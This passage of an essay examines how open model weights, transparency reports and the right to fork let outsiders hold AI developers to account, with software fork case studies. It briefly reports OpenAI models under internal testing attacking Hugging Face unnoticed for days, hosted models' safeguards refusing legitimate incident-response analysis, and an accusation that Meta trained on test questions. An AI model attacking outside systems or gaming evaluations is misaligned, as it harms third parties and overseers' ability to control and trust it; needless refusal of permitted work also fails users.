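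Because Meta had published the weights of the released version, LMArena could test exactly what customers were downloading, and Meta could not quietly improve it first. The published weights were less help in checking the experimental version, which Meta did not release. Without LMArena's records, outsiders would have known that the two versions differed but not much about how.

Outsiders also could not settle a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions used to test it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true", but checking his denial would have required the training data.

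LMArena had no legal authority over Meta, but it could publish its evidence and correct the ranking, and the episode damaged Meta's reputation. This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense because Meta faced informal consequences, although it was free to decide how much to explain.

### Studying how a model works

With the weights, researchers can also look inside the model for the cause of a behaviour. The model turns a message into long lists of numbers and changes them step by step until it produces a reply. Researchers can record those numbers at every step and alter them while the model is running.

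For the children's chatbot, a researcher could give the model pairs of messages that differ only in whether the writer is 12 or 32, and record which numbers inside the model differ. They could then cancel that difference and see whether the reply changes. If the model gives a child advice on buying alcohol, these tests could help show whether it failed to represent the child's age or represented it without using it, which are different problems for its maker to fix.

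Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some research of this kind is impossible through a hosted service, because users see only the model's replies. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has a commercial interest in open weights, but it is hard to see how an outsider could do the experiment above without access to the weights.

Researchers can also compare two versions of a model. If a developer says an update changed only the chatbot's tone, anyone who kept the old weights can ask both versions the same questions and count the refusals in each.

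These methods show what a model does and something about how it does it, but not why training made it that way. A chatbot might ignore children's ages because its training data contained few conversations with children, or because its developer rewarded it for answering every question. The two causes could produce very similar models.

### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, the first open-weight model to rival OpenAI's best at working through problems step by step. The company published the weights and a paper on its method, but not the training data or code. The paper's central claim was that a model could learn much of this step-by-step reasoning through reinforcement learning. Here, that meant the model attempted problems with checkable answers and got a reward for each correct one, and its weights were adjusted to earn more rewards.

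Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project within about a week to fill in what was missing. It planned first to repeat DeepSeek's distillation, in which small models learned from R1's written solutions. It would then repeat the reinforcement learning, and finally combine the methods to turn a base model into a finished one.

The first stage went well. The team had R1 solve a large number of problems, checked many of the answers, and published about 350,000 of the solutions. It then used them to train a model with 7 billion weights and compared it with a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, Open-R1's model scored 52.7% and DeepSeek's scored 51.3%. On MATH-500, another mathematics test, Open-R1's model scored 89.0% and DeepSeek's scored 93.5%.

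Open-R1's results are good evidence that distillation worked roughly as DeepSeek described. They are much weaker evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1 itself, because Open-R1 used the finished R1 to write the solutions in its training data.

A team from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University tested the reinforcement learning more directly in a project called DAPO. DeepSeek had reported that a mid-sized model trained this way scored 47% on the same mathematics competition. When the team trained the same starting model with the basic method from DeepSeek's paper, the model scored only 30%. It scored 50% after the team made several changes of its own to the method. The team published these changes along with its code and data.

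DAPO therefore supported DeepSeek's central claim but also suggested that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. The team's first attempt could also have fallen short because of its own mistakes or different training problems. With DeepSeek's code and data, the team could have told these explanations apart and would probably have saved itself a lot of work.

Money was probably not the main obstacle to repeating R1's training in full. DeepSeek later said that turning its existing base model into R1 cost $294,000, on top of roughly $5.6 million for the base model. Neither figure includes the failed experiments from which DeepSeek learned what to do, and another team might have to repeat many of those.

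### Models that anyone can retrain

A few projects publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, makes the OLMo models. Marin, a project led from Stanford University, announces its experiments before running them and keeps a record of those that fail. Two Swiss public universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre made Apertus. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes Apertus as fully released, including its data and training code.

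With the data, outsiders can check claims they would otherwise have to trust. Apertus's developers say they left out websites that had asked AI companies not to copy them, including sites that asked only after an older collection had copied them. Anyone can search the published data for such a site.

DeepSeek says it trained the base model behind R1 on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by other AI models in the final phase of that training. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company did notice that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which its own model may have learned indirectly. In the dispute over distillation, this could explain why a Chinese model sometimes resembles an American one without anyone having copied it on purpose. Because DeepSeek has not published the data, critics cannot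 count those pages to check the explanation.

OLMo's developers offer a tool, OLMoTrace, that finds passages in the training data that exactly match wording in the model's reply. If OLMo repeats a false rumour about a politician, the tool may find the web page where the rumour appeared. The model could have learned the rumour from that page, but it might have said the same thing if trained only on other pages. Finding out requires retraining the model without the page.

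Retraining a whole model is expensive. A common rule of thumb is that it takes six calculations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | May 2025 | 8 billion | 12.7 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
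| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The Allen Institute used 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for about 56 days to make its largest OLMo 3 model. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to about $2.75 million. Apertus's developers estimated that the largest version would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips.

An experiment can be much smaller. To test whether a filter on the training data makes a chatbot safer for children, researchers could train two models with 1 billion weights each on 100 billion tokens, one with the filter and one without. Each would need about 1/1,900 of the calculations for OLMo 3, so the pair might cost around $3,000 at the same rate, which a university could afford. But a small model may be too limited to give harmful advice even without the filter, so a filter that makes no difference to it might still matter in a large one.

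The fully open projects are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Researchers can use them to learn how training affects models in general, but an explanation that fits OLMo may not fit a closed model trained on different data by different methods. If the maker of the children's chatbot keeps its data secret, researchers can only use experiments on OLMo to work out what to ask the company.

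### What most open releases leave out

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must also release the weights and code, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

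The definition doesn't require developers to release the training data itself. A hospital could release a model trained on medical records without publishing them, as long as it explained what the records contained and how it had selected and processed them. That seems a sensible compromise for private data, but it limits what outsiders can check. If the hospital's description left out a group of patients by mistake, readers couldn't tell.

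Few well-known releases provide even the description. Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the "data recipe" that the definition asks for. Apertus cannot have been one of the sixteen, given how Mozilla describes it, so the count shows what prominent developers do rather than what is possible. The finding is more credible because Mozilla campaigns for open technology and had little reason to make open models look less open than they are.

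*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, models and effects on society. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Part of the fall came from the researchers raising their standards for several questions and adding companies that had not taken part before. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

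Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones. On the published figures, the averages were about 50 and 35, but without IBM the open average falls to about 39. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, and Meta's score halved in a year. Writer, a closed developer that sells to businesses, outscored four of the five open ones.

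The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. One plausible reason is that a bank or an insurer can refuse to buy a model until the developer answers its questions, while somebody who downloads free weights has nothing to bargain with. But with so few companies, this could easily be a coincidence.

The index may underrate open weights as a check because it counts what companies disclose, not what outsiders can find out for themselves. Publishing the weights earns a company one point out of 100, even though it lets anyone run the tests that CAISI ran. The low scores still help identify what such tests cannot reveal. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their use of computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects. None of them adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model, information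 people needed to judge the accusation against Llama 4.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

Open weights can also help people investigate things other than the model. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company wanted to use AI to help work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried leading models through commercial services. The analysis involved sending them real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

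Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The company finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days, and neither the attacker's data nor the passwords and keys mentioned in it left the company's systems. Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It also wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

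At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that the attackers were OpenAI's own models. If the only capable models had been hosted American ones, Hugging Face might have needed help from the company whose models had attacked it. An investigator who depends on the company being investigated is in a weak position, even if that company behaves well.

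The case for open weights here is good but not decisive, because closed developers could solve much of the problem by vetting security teams in advance and giving them access with fewer restrictions. That would not help a team that wanted to keep its data on its own systems, or one whose findings might embarrass the developer. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in this conclusion because its business depends on distributing open models, though its account of the blocked requests is specific enough that the companies concerned could deny it if it were wrong.

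GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face learn what had happened on its own systems. But Hugging Face could not use it to find out how OpenAI had lost control of its models, or why OpenAI's staff, by Perrigo's account, did not notice for several days, because that evidence was inside OpenAI.

### What a download does not contain

OpenAI was testing the models internally when they attacked Hugging Face. A rule requiring developers to publish the weights of every model they sell would not have exposed what was happening, because it would not apply to unreleased models. For months before releasing a model, developers can use it to write code or help build its successor, and they may never release it.

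The released weights are only part of what customers use. A company that runs a chatbot normally adds hidden instructions and filters, and may compress the model to save money. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services might give different results from its tests of the weights, especially on safeguards. It chose a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because it inferred that Z.ai served that version to users. The children's chatbot could therefore fail every test on a researcher's computer and still be fairly safe on the company's website, or pass them all and be dangerous there because of a badly written instruction. Other companies may also run modified versions, which tests of the original do not cover.

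Open weights make it harder to find out how people use a model. The operator of a hosted service can count how many users ask for medical advice and notice when somebody tries to commit fraud. Tse and colleagues point out that developers can no longer see this once anyone can run a copy. The House committees found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. A developer that publishes its weights may be unable to tell a regulator how many children use its model.

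Companies document some of this, but the public may not see it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that, under voluntary commitments and recent laws, companies increasingly disclose information in private. Private disclosure can be enough for accountability if the regulator who receives it asks good questions and can act on the answers. But outsiders then have to trust the regulator and cannot test the company's claims themselves.

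Managers' decisions are the hardest to work out from a model. Suppose a company launched a chatbot in April that gave children harmful advice. The launch was reckless if staff had warned about the problem in March, but it may have been an honest mistake if they discovered it in May. The weights would be identical in both cases.

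## How the right to fork restrains those who control software

Inspectors who find a fault in a model can publicise the fault, but they cannot make the developer fix it. Programmers faced the same problem with software owners long before modern AI. One answer is the right to fork, which open-source licences give them.

### Exit, voice and forks

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. For example, a customer of a bad phone company can switch to another or write to head office.

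People who leave usually take nothing with them. If a thousand volunteers spend ten years improving a company's online map and then fall out with the company, they can stop contributing, but the company keeps the map. If the licence allows forking, they can take a complete copy of the map, but not the company's name, servers or staff, so a fork often starts out somewhat worse than the original.

The founders of a fork also need some voice, because they have to persuade others to join them. The programmer David Wheeler, quoted in *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024), compared starting a fork to calling a strike or a "vote of no confidence" in a parliament.

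### When a threat to fork is credible

Users will fork a program only if they expect to do better than by staying. Call the value of the forked project to its users F, the cost of starting and maintaining it C, and the value of staying with the owner S. A fork is credible when

F − C > S

Suppose a program is worth $90 million a year to its users. A fork would be worth $80 million and cost $30 million a year, so they could get $50 million by leaving. The owner can raise prices or add restrictions until staying is worth only $50 million, but beyond that, the users gain by forking. If the fork would cost $100 million, they would lose $20 million by leaving, so the right to fork would not restrain the owner.

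Switching to a rival product often protects users less than forking does. Suppose the best rival would be worth $20 million to these users after the trouble of switching. If they could not fork the program, its owner could reduce the value they get from it to $20 million, instead of only to $50 million.

An owner who understands this will stop before users leave, so the right can protect them even if nobody forks. *Perspectives on Code Forking and Sustainability in Open Source Software* calls the possibility of forking "the invisible hand of sustainability". This effect is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders rarely hear about changes an owner decided against for fear of a fork.

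The condition treats the users as one group, but someone has to pay for the fork. Suppose the owner reduces the value of staying to $40 million. A fork would then give users another $40 million of value at a cost of $30 million. Ten thousand equal users would each gain $4,000, so none would pay for the fork alone, and each would rather let the others pay, much like the small shareholders in Hart and Zingales's model. A single company that stood to get $32 million of the gain would pay for the whole fork itself. The threat is therefore stronger when a few large users have a lot at stake.

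### LibreOffice

OpenOffice.org, a free office suite, belonged to Sun Microsystems until Oracle bought Sun in 2010. Contributors complained about control, not a new licence, and commentators doubted that Oracle would keep the project going. On 28 September 2010, a group of contributors announced a fork, LibreOffice, and a nonprofit to run it, The Document Foundation. In *Today, we are celebrating sixteen years of LibreOffice's independence*, Vignoli (2026) credits LibreOffice's success to a structure in which the foundation holds all the assets and no single company can control the community. Vignoli speaks for the foundation, so this is not an independent assessment.

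Early figures support the claim that the fork attracted people. In *Long-Term Sustainability of Open Source Software Communities beyond a Fork*, Gamalielsson and Lundell (2012) counted 148 people who made commits (recorded changes to the code) in the 15 months before the fork and 424 in the 15 months after it. The number of organisations, judged by email addresses, rose from 52 to 194. Sun and Oracle employees had dominated the work before the fork, but the software company Red Hat became the largest contributor afterwards. Experienced contributors still mattered most, since the 102 people who were active both before and after the fork had made 94% of all commits since 2000.

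Oracle did not reconcile with LibreOffice, the fork of OpenOffice.org. OpenOffice.org went to the Apache Software Foundation, where it languished, according to Brockmeier (2026) in *Digging into drama at The Document Foundation*. A later comparison by Gamalielsson and Lundell, quoted in LWN's *Paper*, found that LibreOffice had so far been better at attracting contributors. LibreOffice is still active. Saunders (2026), in *LibreOffice project and community recap*, counts 297 developers in the year to September 2026 and reports that the latest version passed a million downloads in its first week.

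The fork's contributors have since had their own fight over control. In 2026 The Document Foundation removed about 30 people from its membership because they worked for or with Collabora, a company that sells products based on LibreOffice. They may still contribute code but cannot vote for the foundation's board. Brockmeier reports that Collabora's 47 developers had written 43% of the previous year's patches, while the foundation's eight developers had written 37%.

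The foundation says that earlier boards awarded contracts to companies with representatives on the board, which put its nonprofit status at risk. Collabora's *TDF ejects its core developers* calls this "unproven legal concerns and guilt by association". Thorsten Behrens, a former director who now works for Collabora, told Brockmeier that it looked like a power grab by an unpopular board before an overdue election.

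The foundation may have stopped its largest contributor from capturing its board, or the board may have got rid of voters it disliked. The foundation has not published the audits it relies on, so outsiders cannot easily tell which. Collabora responded much as LibreOffice's founders had in 2010. It said it would do less work on LibreOffice and concentrate on its own suite. In July, *Collabora Office 26.04 Takes On Open Source's Office Disrupter Wannabes* (Hall, 2026) covered that suite's release. The fork had put new people in charge of LibreOffice, but contributors still needed a way to hold them to account.

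### Terraform and OpenTofu

Terraform is a program that sets up a company's servers and networks from descriptions in text files. In August 2023 its owner, HashiCorp, replaced its open-source licence with one that restricts competing commercial services. Internal use remained free, according to cloudmagazin (2026), so the value of staying with Terraform hardly changed for most users but fell sharply for companies that sold services built on it.

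Those companies first signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the change and threatening a fork if it did not. More than 100 companies supported it, according to OpenTofu's announcement of the fork 15 days after the licence change. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, took on the new project.

The OpenTofu fork was expensive. Harness, Spacelift and env0 each promised to pay for five full-time developers for at least five years, and Scalr promised three, according to the OpenTofu pledge page. The total of 18 matches the minimum that the Linux Foundation announced. If each developer cost $200,000 a year, the bill would be $18 million over five years.

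Some large users moved to OpenTofu. The investment company Fidelity transferred records covering more than 4 million pieces of its computer systems, cloudmagazin reports. But Scalr's *OpenTofu vs Terraform* confirms that HashiCorp still had Terraform under the restrictive licence in November 2026, and IBM had bought HashiCorp for $6.4 billion the year before. The right to fork let OpenTofu's backers escape the licence change, but it did not prevent or reverse it.

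### Redis and Valkey

Redis keeps data in a computer's memory so that websites can fetch it quickly. In 2018 its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, promised that Redis "is, and will remain, BSD licensed", which meant that almost anyone could use it for almost anything. The company that owns it, also called Redis, broke that promise in March 2024. The new terms stopped cloud companies from selling Redis as a service without an agreement. The company's chief executive complained in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (Trollope, 2025) that cloud providers had taken the profits without contributing in proportion.

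Eight days after the change, former Redis contributors launched a fork called Valkey under the Linux Foundation, with support from their employers. *Community Erosion Post License Change* (Visser, 2025) found that Valkey received an average of 80 proposed code changes a month in 2025, against 42 for Redis. Visser works for Percona, which contributes to Valkey. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) counted commits instead and found Valkey only slightly ahead in most months. RedMonk's smaller lead is probably the safer estimate because not every proposed change is accepted, though its clients include Amazon, Google and Percona. RedMonk also notes that most forks decline soon after they start, and that Valkey had not.

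Redis partly gave way in May 2025 by offering its software under another recognised open-source licence, the AGPL, which requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to share the modifications. Trollope conceded that the 2024 change had hurt the company's relationship with its community, but he also counted the fork as a success of sorts, because Amazon and Google now had to maintain their own version. The fork probably contributed to the move to the AGPL, but it is hard to say how much. Sanfilippo, who had rejoined the company, wrote as antirez that employees had been arguing for the AGPL for a long time.

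### What happened to the contributors

Dawn Foster, director of data science at CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source software, compared these two forks with a third, OpenSearch. Amazon created OpenSearch in 2021 by forking the search program Elasticsearch after its owner, Elastic, adopted restrictive terms. The table combines the 2024 study with newer figures for Valkey from *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026). It covers only regular contributors, meaning people with at least ten commits to Elasticsearch or OpenSearch, or at least five to one of the other projects.

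| Original and fork | Outsiders' share of commits to the original, year before | Outsiders' share afterwards | Regular contributors in the fork's first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, OpenSearch | 1% | 1% | 9, of whom 7 worked for Amazon |
| Terraform, OpenTofu | 1% | 1% | 31 people at 11 organisations |
| Redis, Valkey | 54% | 0% in the first six months | 52 people at 13 companies |

Elastic and HashiCorp had few outside contributors to lose. Redis lost all of its regular outside contributors, and 22 of the 52 contributors to its fork, Valkey, had worked on Redis. None of the 31 contributors to OpenTofu, the fork of HashiCorp's Terraform, had worked on Terraform, so people can evidently maintain a fork of code they did not write, at least if they are paid to learn it.

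Who runs the fork also matters. Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the code added to OpenSearch in its first year, so users who left Elastic had mostly moved from one company's control to another's. Amazon gave the project to the Linux Foundation in 2024.

Successful forks are the exception. Foster counts about 18 projects that companies moved to restrictive licences after 2018, and only five lasting forks. MongoDB, the database company that began the trend, never faced one. In some of the other cases, the owner may have left users enough freedom that a fork was not worthwhile, while in others nobody may have been able to pay for one. The count leaves out owners who kept their licences open because they feared a fork.

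Elastic also added the AGPL in 2024, so two of the three owners in the table later softened their terms. That suggests forks put some pressure on owners, but the owners may have relented because the restrictions weren't profitable. Foster cites an earlier RedMonk analysis that found no evidence that restricting licenses improved companies' financial results.

### Why outsiders may still want a say

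If the right to fork fully protected outsiders, they would have little reason to care who controlled the original. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, examined a case that comes close to testing this. Meta created PyTorch, the software behind much of today's AI research, and controlled it until September 2022, when it handed control to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. The transfer changed who could decide PyTorch's future, but not its licence, which already let anyone copy and fork it.

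Yue and Nagle studied the records of 4,138 contributors from before and after the PyTorch handover. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher. Meta's participation rose briefly and then fell sharply, so the overall number of contributors grew only a little. The increase from outside companies came from chip makers, while companies that only used PyTorch contributed about as much as before.

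Their explanation is that a chip maker has to spend money making PyTorch work well on its own chips, and whoever controls PyTorch could later drop support for them. A company that only builds applications has less to fear because it can keep using the version it has. The chip maker could fork PyTorch and restore the support, but this would help little if its customers stayed with the official version. F is therefore low for the chip maker, no matter how easy it is to fork.

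The study covers only one project, and demand for AI chips was growing quickly at the time. Yue and Nagle partly allowed for that growth by comparing PyTorch with TensorFlow, Google's rival software, whose contributors experienced it too. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, which gained control of PyTorch, though according to the paper the foundation had no role in the work. The result is still good evidence that a right to leave is a poor substitute for a say in decisions when leaving is useful only if others leave too.

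### Tang's case for forking, and "just fork it"

In *Software Freedom as Civic Care*, Audrey Tang, a programmer who became Taiwan's first digital minister, argues that it matters less whether a system is perfect than whether the people who inherit it can repair it. Tang worked on Apple's Siri for six years and thought the engineers cared deeply about whether it understood a grandmother in Taipei. But if it didn't, the grandmother could only complain and hope the next version would be better. If she could ask somebody to maintain a fork for her, she would not have to wait for Apple. Tang wants communities that run AI systems to have the right to refuse updates and to fork, although model weights are harder to maintain than source code.

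Tang's father used to consult ChatGPT about his medical needs, and it began to suggest fantastical treatments. The family set up its own assistant, which he now uses in a group chat that the rest of the family can read. ChatGPT is closed, so they could not fork it, but they can correct their own assistant. Few families include two experienced programmers, as Tang's does, and the family's switch did not improve the advice ChatGPT gave other users.

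Critics commonly object that telling dissatisfied users to "just fork it" favours people with money and skill, and that it asks them to leave rather than argue for changes.

The software cases largely support the first objection. Four companies promised to pay OpenTofu's developers, and Amazon has more contributors to Valkey than any other company. Foster writes in *The Shifting Power Dynamics in Open Source* (2025) that forks move power towards maintainers and contributors, but that large cloud companies pay many of them. HashiCorp and Redis both restricted businesses that could afford to fork. An owner who imposed such restrictions only on schools and small charities would probably face less risk of a fork.

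People who cannot pay for a fork may still benefit from one. A school can download LibreOffice without writing any code, and it gets much of what it wants if its needs resemble those of the companies and donors who support the project. But a blind pupil who needs better screen reader support may get nothing from a fork whose sponsors have other priorities.

Forks also need maintainers, and Tang describes how lonely and risky that work can be. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used program for compressing files. Somebody had spent two years winning the trust of its overworked maintainer to plant it. Splitting a project may leave each half with fewer people to notice such an attack.

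The second objection resembles Hirschman's worry that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. After Redis lost its regular outside contributors, anyone who stayed had fewer independent developers to argue for them inside the project. A threat to leave can also strengthen voice, and OpenTofu's backers hoped it would when they petitioned HashiCorp before forking. By the time they forked, HashiCorp had not said it intended to reverse the change, and the right to fork did not oblige it to explain why.

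## Whether an AI model can be forked in the same way

Redis's former contributors could fork it because they had everything they needed to keep developing it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model also gets a complete working copy, but usually cannot build its successor. A forked model therefore tends to fall behind within months unless whoever forked it can repeat their changes on a newer model.

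### What a model fork inherits

| | Fork of a program | Fork of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | The full source code | The finished weights, usually without the training data |
| Making a change | Edit the lines responsible | Train the model further on chosen examples, then test it |
| Taking in the original's later improvements | Copy the changed lines | Usually repeat the extra training on the newer model |
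| Producing a much better version | Pay programmers | Pay for a new training run as well |

Suppose the group of schools forks the children's chatbot and wants to stop it giving advice on buying alcohol. In an ordinary program, a programmer could find and delete the lines that produced the advice, but a model has no such lines. The schools would have to fine-tune it on examples of better answers, which slightly changes a very large number of weights, and then test whether the advice has stopped and whether the model has become worse at anything else. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) points out that programmers can trace a line of code to its author and argue about it, while the choices behind a model's weights are hidden.

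Two software projects with a common origin can share fixes long after they split. If Valkey's developers fix a bug in code that Redis also contains, Redis's developers can usually copy the fix. People can combine models too, most simply by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.44 in one fine-tuned version and 0.38 in another, the combined model uses 0.41. But averaging can dilute the changes in both versions, and it works best when they come from the same original. If the developer trains a new model from scratch, its weights have no natural counterparts in the old one.

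Volunteers can maintain a program a few evenings at a time, but a training run requires a large sum of money at once. DeepSeek reports spending about 19 times as much on its base model as on turning that model into R1. Outsiders who modify a model normally pay for something like the second step and rely on a company to pay for the base model.

### Why a fine-tuned copy ages

Software also decays, because operating systems change and attackers find security holes, but its maintainers can fix each problem as it appears and keep their earlier fixes. A model's general ability comes mostly from its original training. Fine-tuning can direct that ability but seldom improves it much.

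Suppose the schools' fine-tuning raises the chatbot's share of safe answers from 90% to 98%, and the chatbot still solves 60% of their maths problems. Six months later, the developer releases a new model that solves 80% of the problems and answers safely 92% of the time. The schools can keep the safer model or take the one that is better at maths. To get both advantages, they have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on the new model. If this costs $50,000 and they do it three times a year, they will spend $150,000 a year to keep a safer version of the developer's latest model.

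A group that maintains its own examples and tests can reuse them on each new model, so it could stay independent for years without keeping any one set of weights for long. Some users may never need to do even this, because an old model works as well as it ever did. A hospital that uses one only to sort letters by department may have no reason to replace it.

### How long communities stay with a model

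Choksi and colleagues investigated whether lasting communities form around models. They collected public data on every model on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024, including users' comments and proposed changes. The data covered 1,122,334 models from 247,838 accounts. Only 8.5% of the models had attracted any comments or proposals. Activity around those models lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people.

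The most common of the three patterns described in the study was obsolescence, in which a model attracted a burst of comments at its release, far fewer after about 50 days, and often none after that. Larger communities declined more steeply, whereas popular software projects tend to last longer. Outsiders mostly proposed changes to a model's documentation, since they could do little to improve weights that someone else had already trained.

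Other communities moved from one model to the next. Users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own computers, gathered around each new model to ask how to get it working. The study found similar groups interested in art, finance and role-playing. Interest in each model faded quickly. For software, the equivalent would be "a hostile fork occurring every 50 days". Even so, comments across the whole site were almost nine times as frequent at the end of the period as at the beginning.

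A few communities persisted. One formed around Geneformer, a model for studying gene activity, whose makers had published their method and let anyone use the model. The maintainer replied to requests for data and code, and outsiders contributed substantial technical work. The community around Meta's Llama 3 also lasted, but many of its discussions were complaints from people Meta had refused access. Some users directed them to copies others had uploaded.

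Choksi and colleagues conclude that forking will probably never give people as much leverage over models as over software, because users will have moved on before anyone can organise a fork. They have good evidence that people discuss a model only briefly, but weaker evidence about how long people use it. Many comments were requests for technical help, which people stop making once the model works. The study also did not cover Discord and Reddit, where some longer-lived groups meet, and it ended shortly before DeepSeek released R1.

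Moving to another model is a kind of exit. If someone else has released a comparable model, a developer can't easily impose bad terms on users who are ready to leave after 50 days. But frequent switching weakens voice, since few people stay long enough to agree on rules, choose maintainers or press the developer for an explanation.

### What Perplexity changed in DeepSeek-R1

A fork can still correct a particular fault. DeepSeek-R1 evaded many questions on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, or gave the government's answers. In early 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, published an altered version called R1 1776. According to eWeek, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 such subjects, wrote questions about them, and trained the model further to answer them openly. When researchers asked the original model how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share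 price, it made no forecast and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. The altered version discussed the financial risks, including Chinese retaliation against American companies.

*R1 1776*, Perplexity's notes on its altered version of DeepSeek's model, describes a test in which human reviewers and other AI models looked for evasive answers on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Perplexity also found that the altered model did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning. DeepSeek could hardly have made this change itself, because it has to obey Chinese law. But it had published the model's weights, so Perplexity could make the change and let everyone else use the result.

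Most of DeepSeek's other choices remained. R1 1776 had the same architecture as R1, with 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek had selected nearly all the text it was trained on. Perplexity could retrain the model on the subjects it thought to list, but without the original training data, Perplexity could not see what DeepSeek had left out. If R1 was biased in favor of Chinese companies, for example, that bias might have survived because Perplexity had not listed it.

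Perplexity also replaced DeepSeek's judgement with its own. It called the model's new answers "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but it had chosen the questions, the training examples and the test. Users who distrusted both companies could fine-tune the model again at their own expense.

R1 1776 was soon outdated. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an improved R1, which scored 142 on a general index of ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. By April 2026 the best open-weight model in the same data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 152, a gap slightly larger than the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To offer users Kimi's ability with the corrected answers, Perplexity would have had to check Kimi for censorship and probably train it in much the same way as it had trained R1.

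### How far open-weight models lag

Perplexity and the schools can start again from a better model only if somebody publishes one. The further open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the worse this option is. Researchers usually measure the lag by how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

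Other estimates of the lag range from about three to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of the group's estimates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, measures hacking ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, uses a general index.

| Source | Open-weight model | Tasks | Lag |
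|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | General index | 177 days |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | General index | 3.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks on a network | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best ones, from January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
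| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. The three figures for GLM-5.2 describe the same weights, but the model did relatively worse at planning and carrying out a long attack than at solving a short problem. A model can be close to the best overall but far behind in one field. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a British and American government assessment of hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

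Developers can also prepare their models for public tests. This may partly explain why CAISI, which used some unpublished tasks, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their selection of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it. A user who leaves a closed developer usually gives up the developer's software as well as the model.

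The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Over the next 29 days it grew to 93 days because no better open-weight model appeared. All of these figures exclude unreleased closed models, so open-weight models are probably further behind what the leading companies can do in private.

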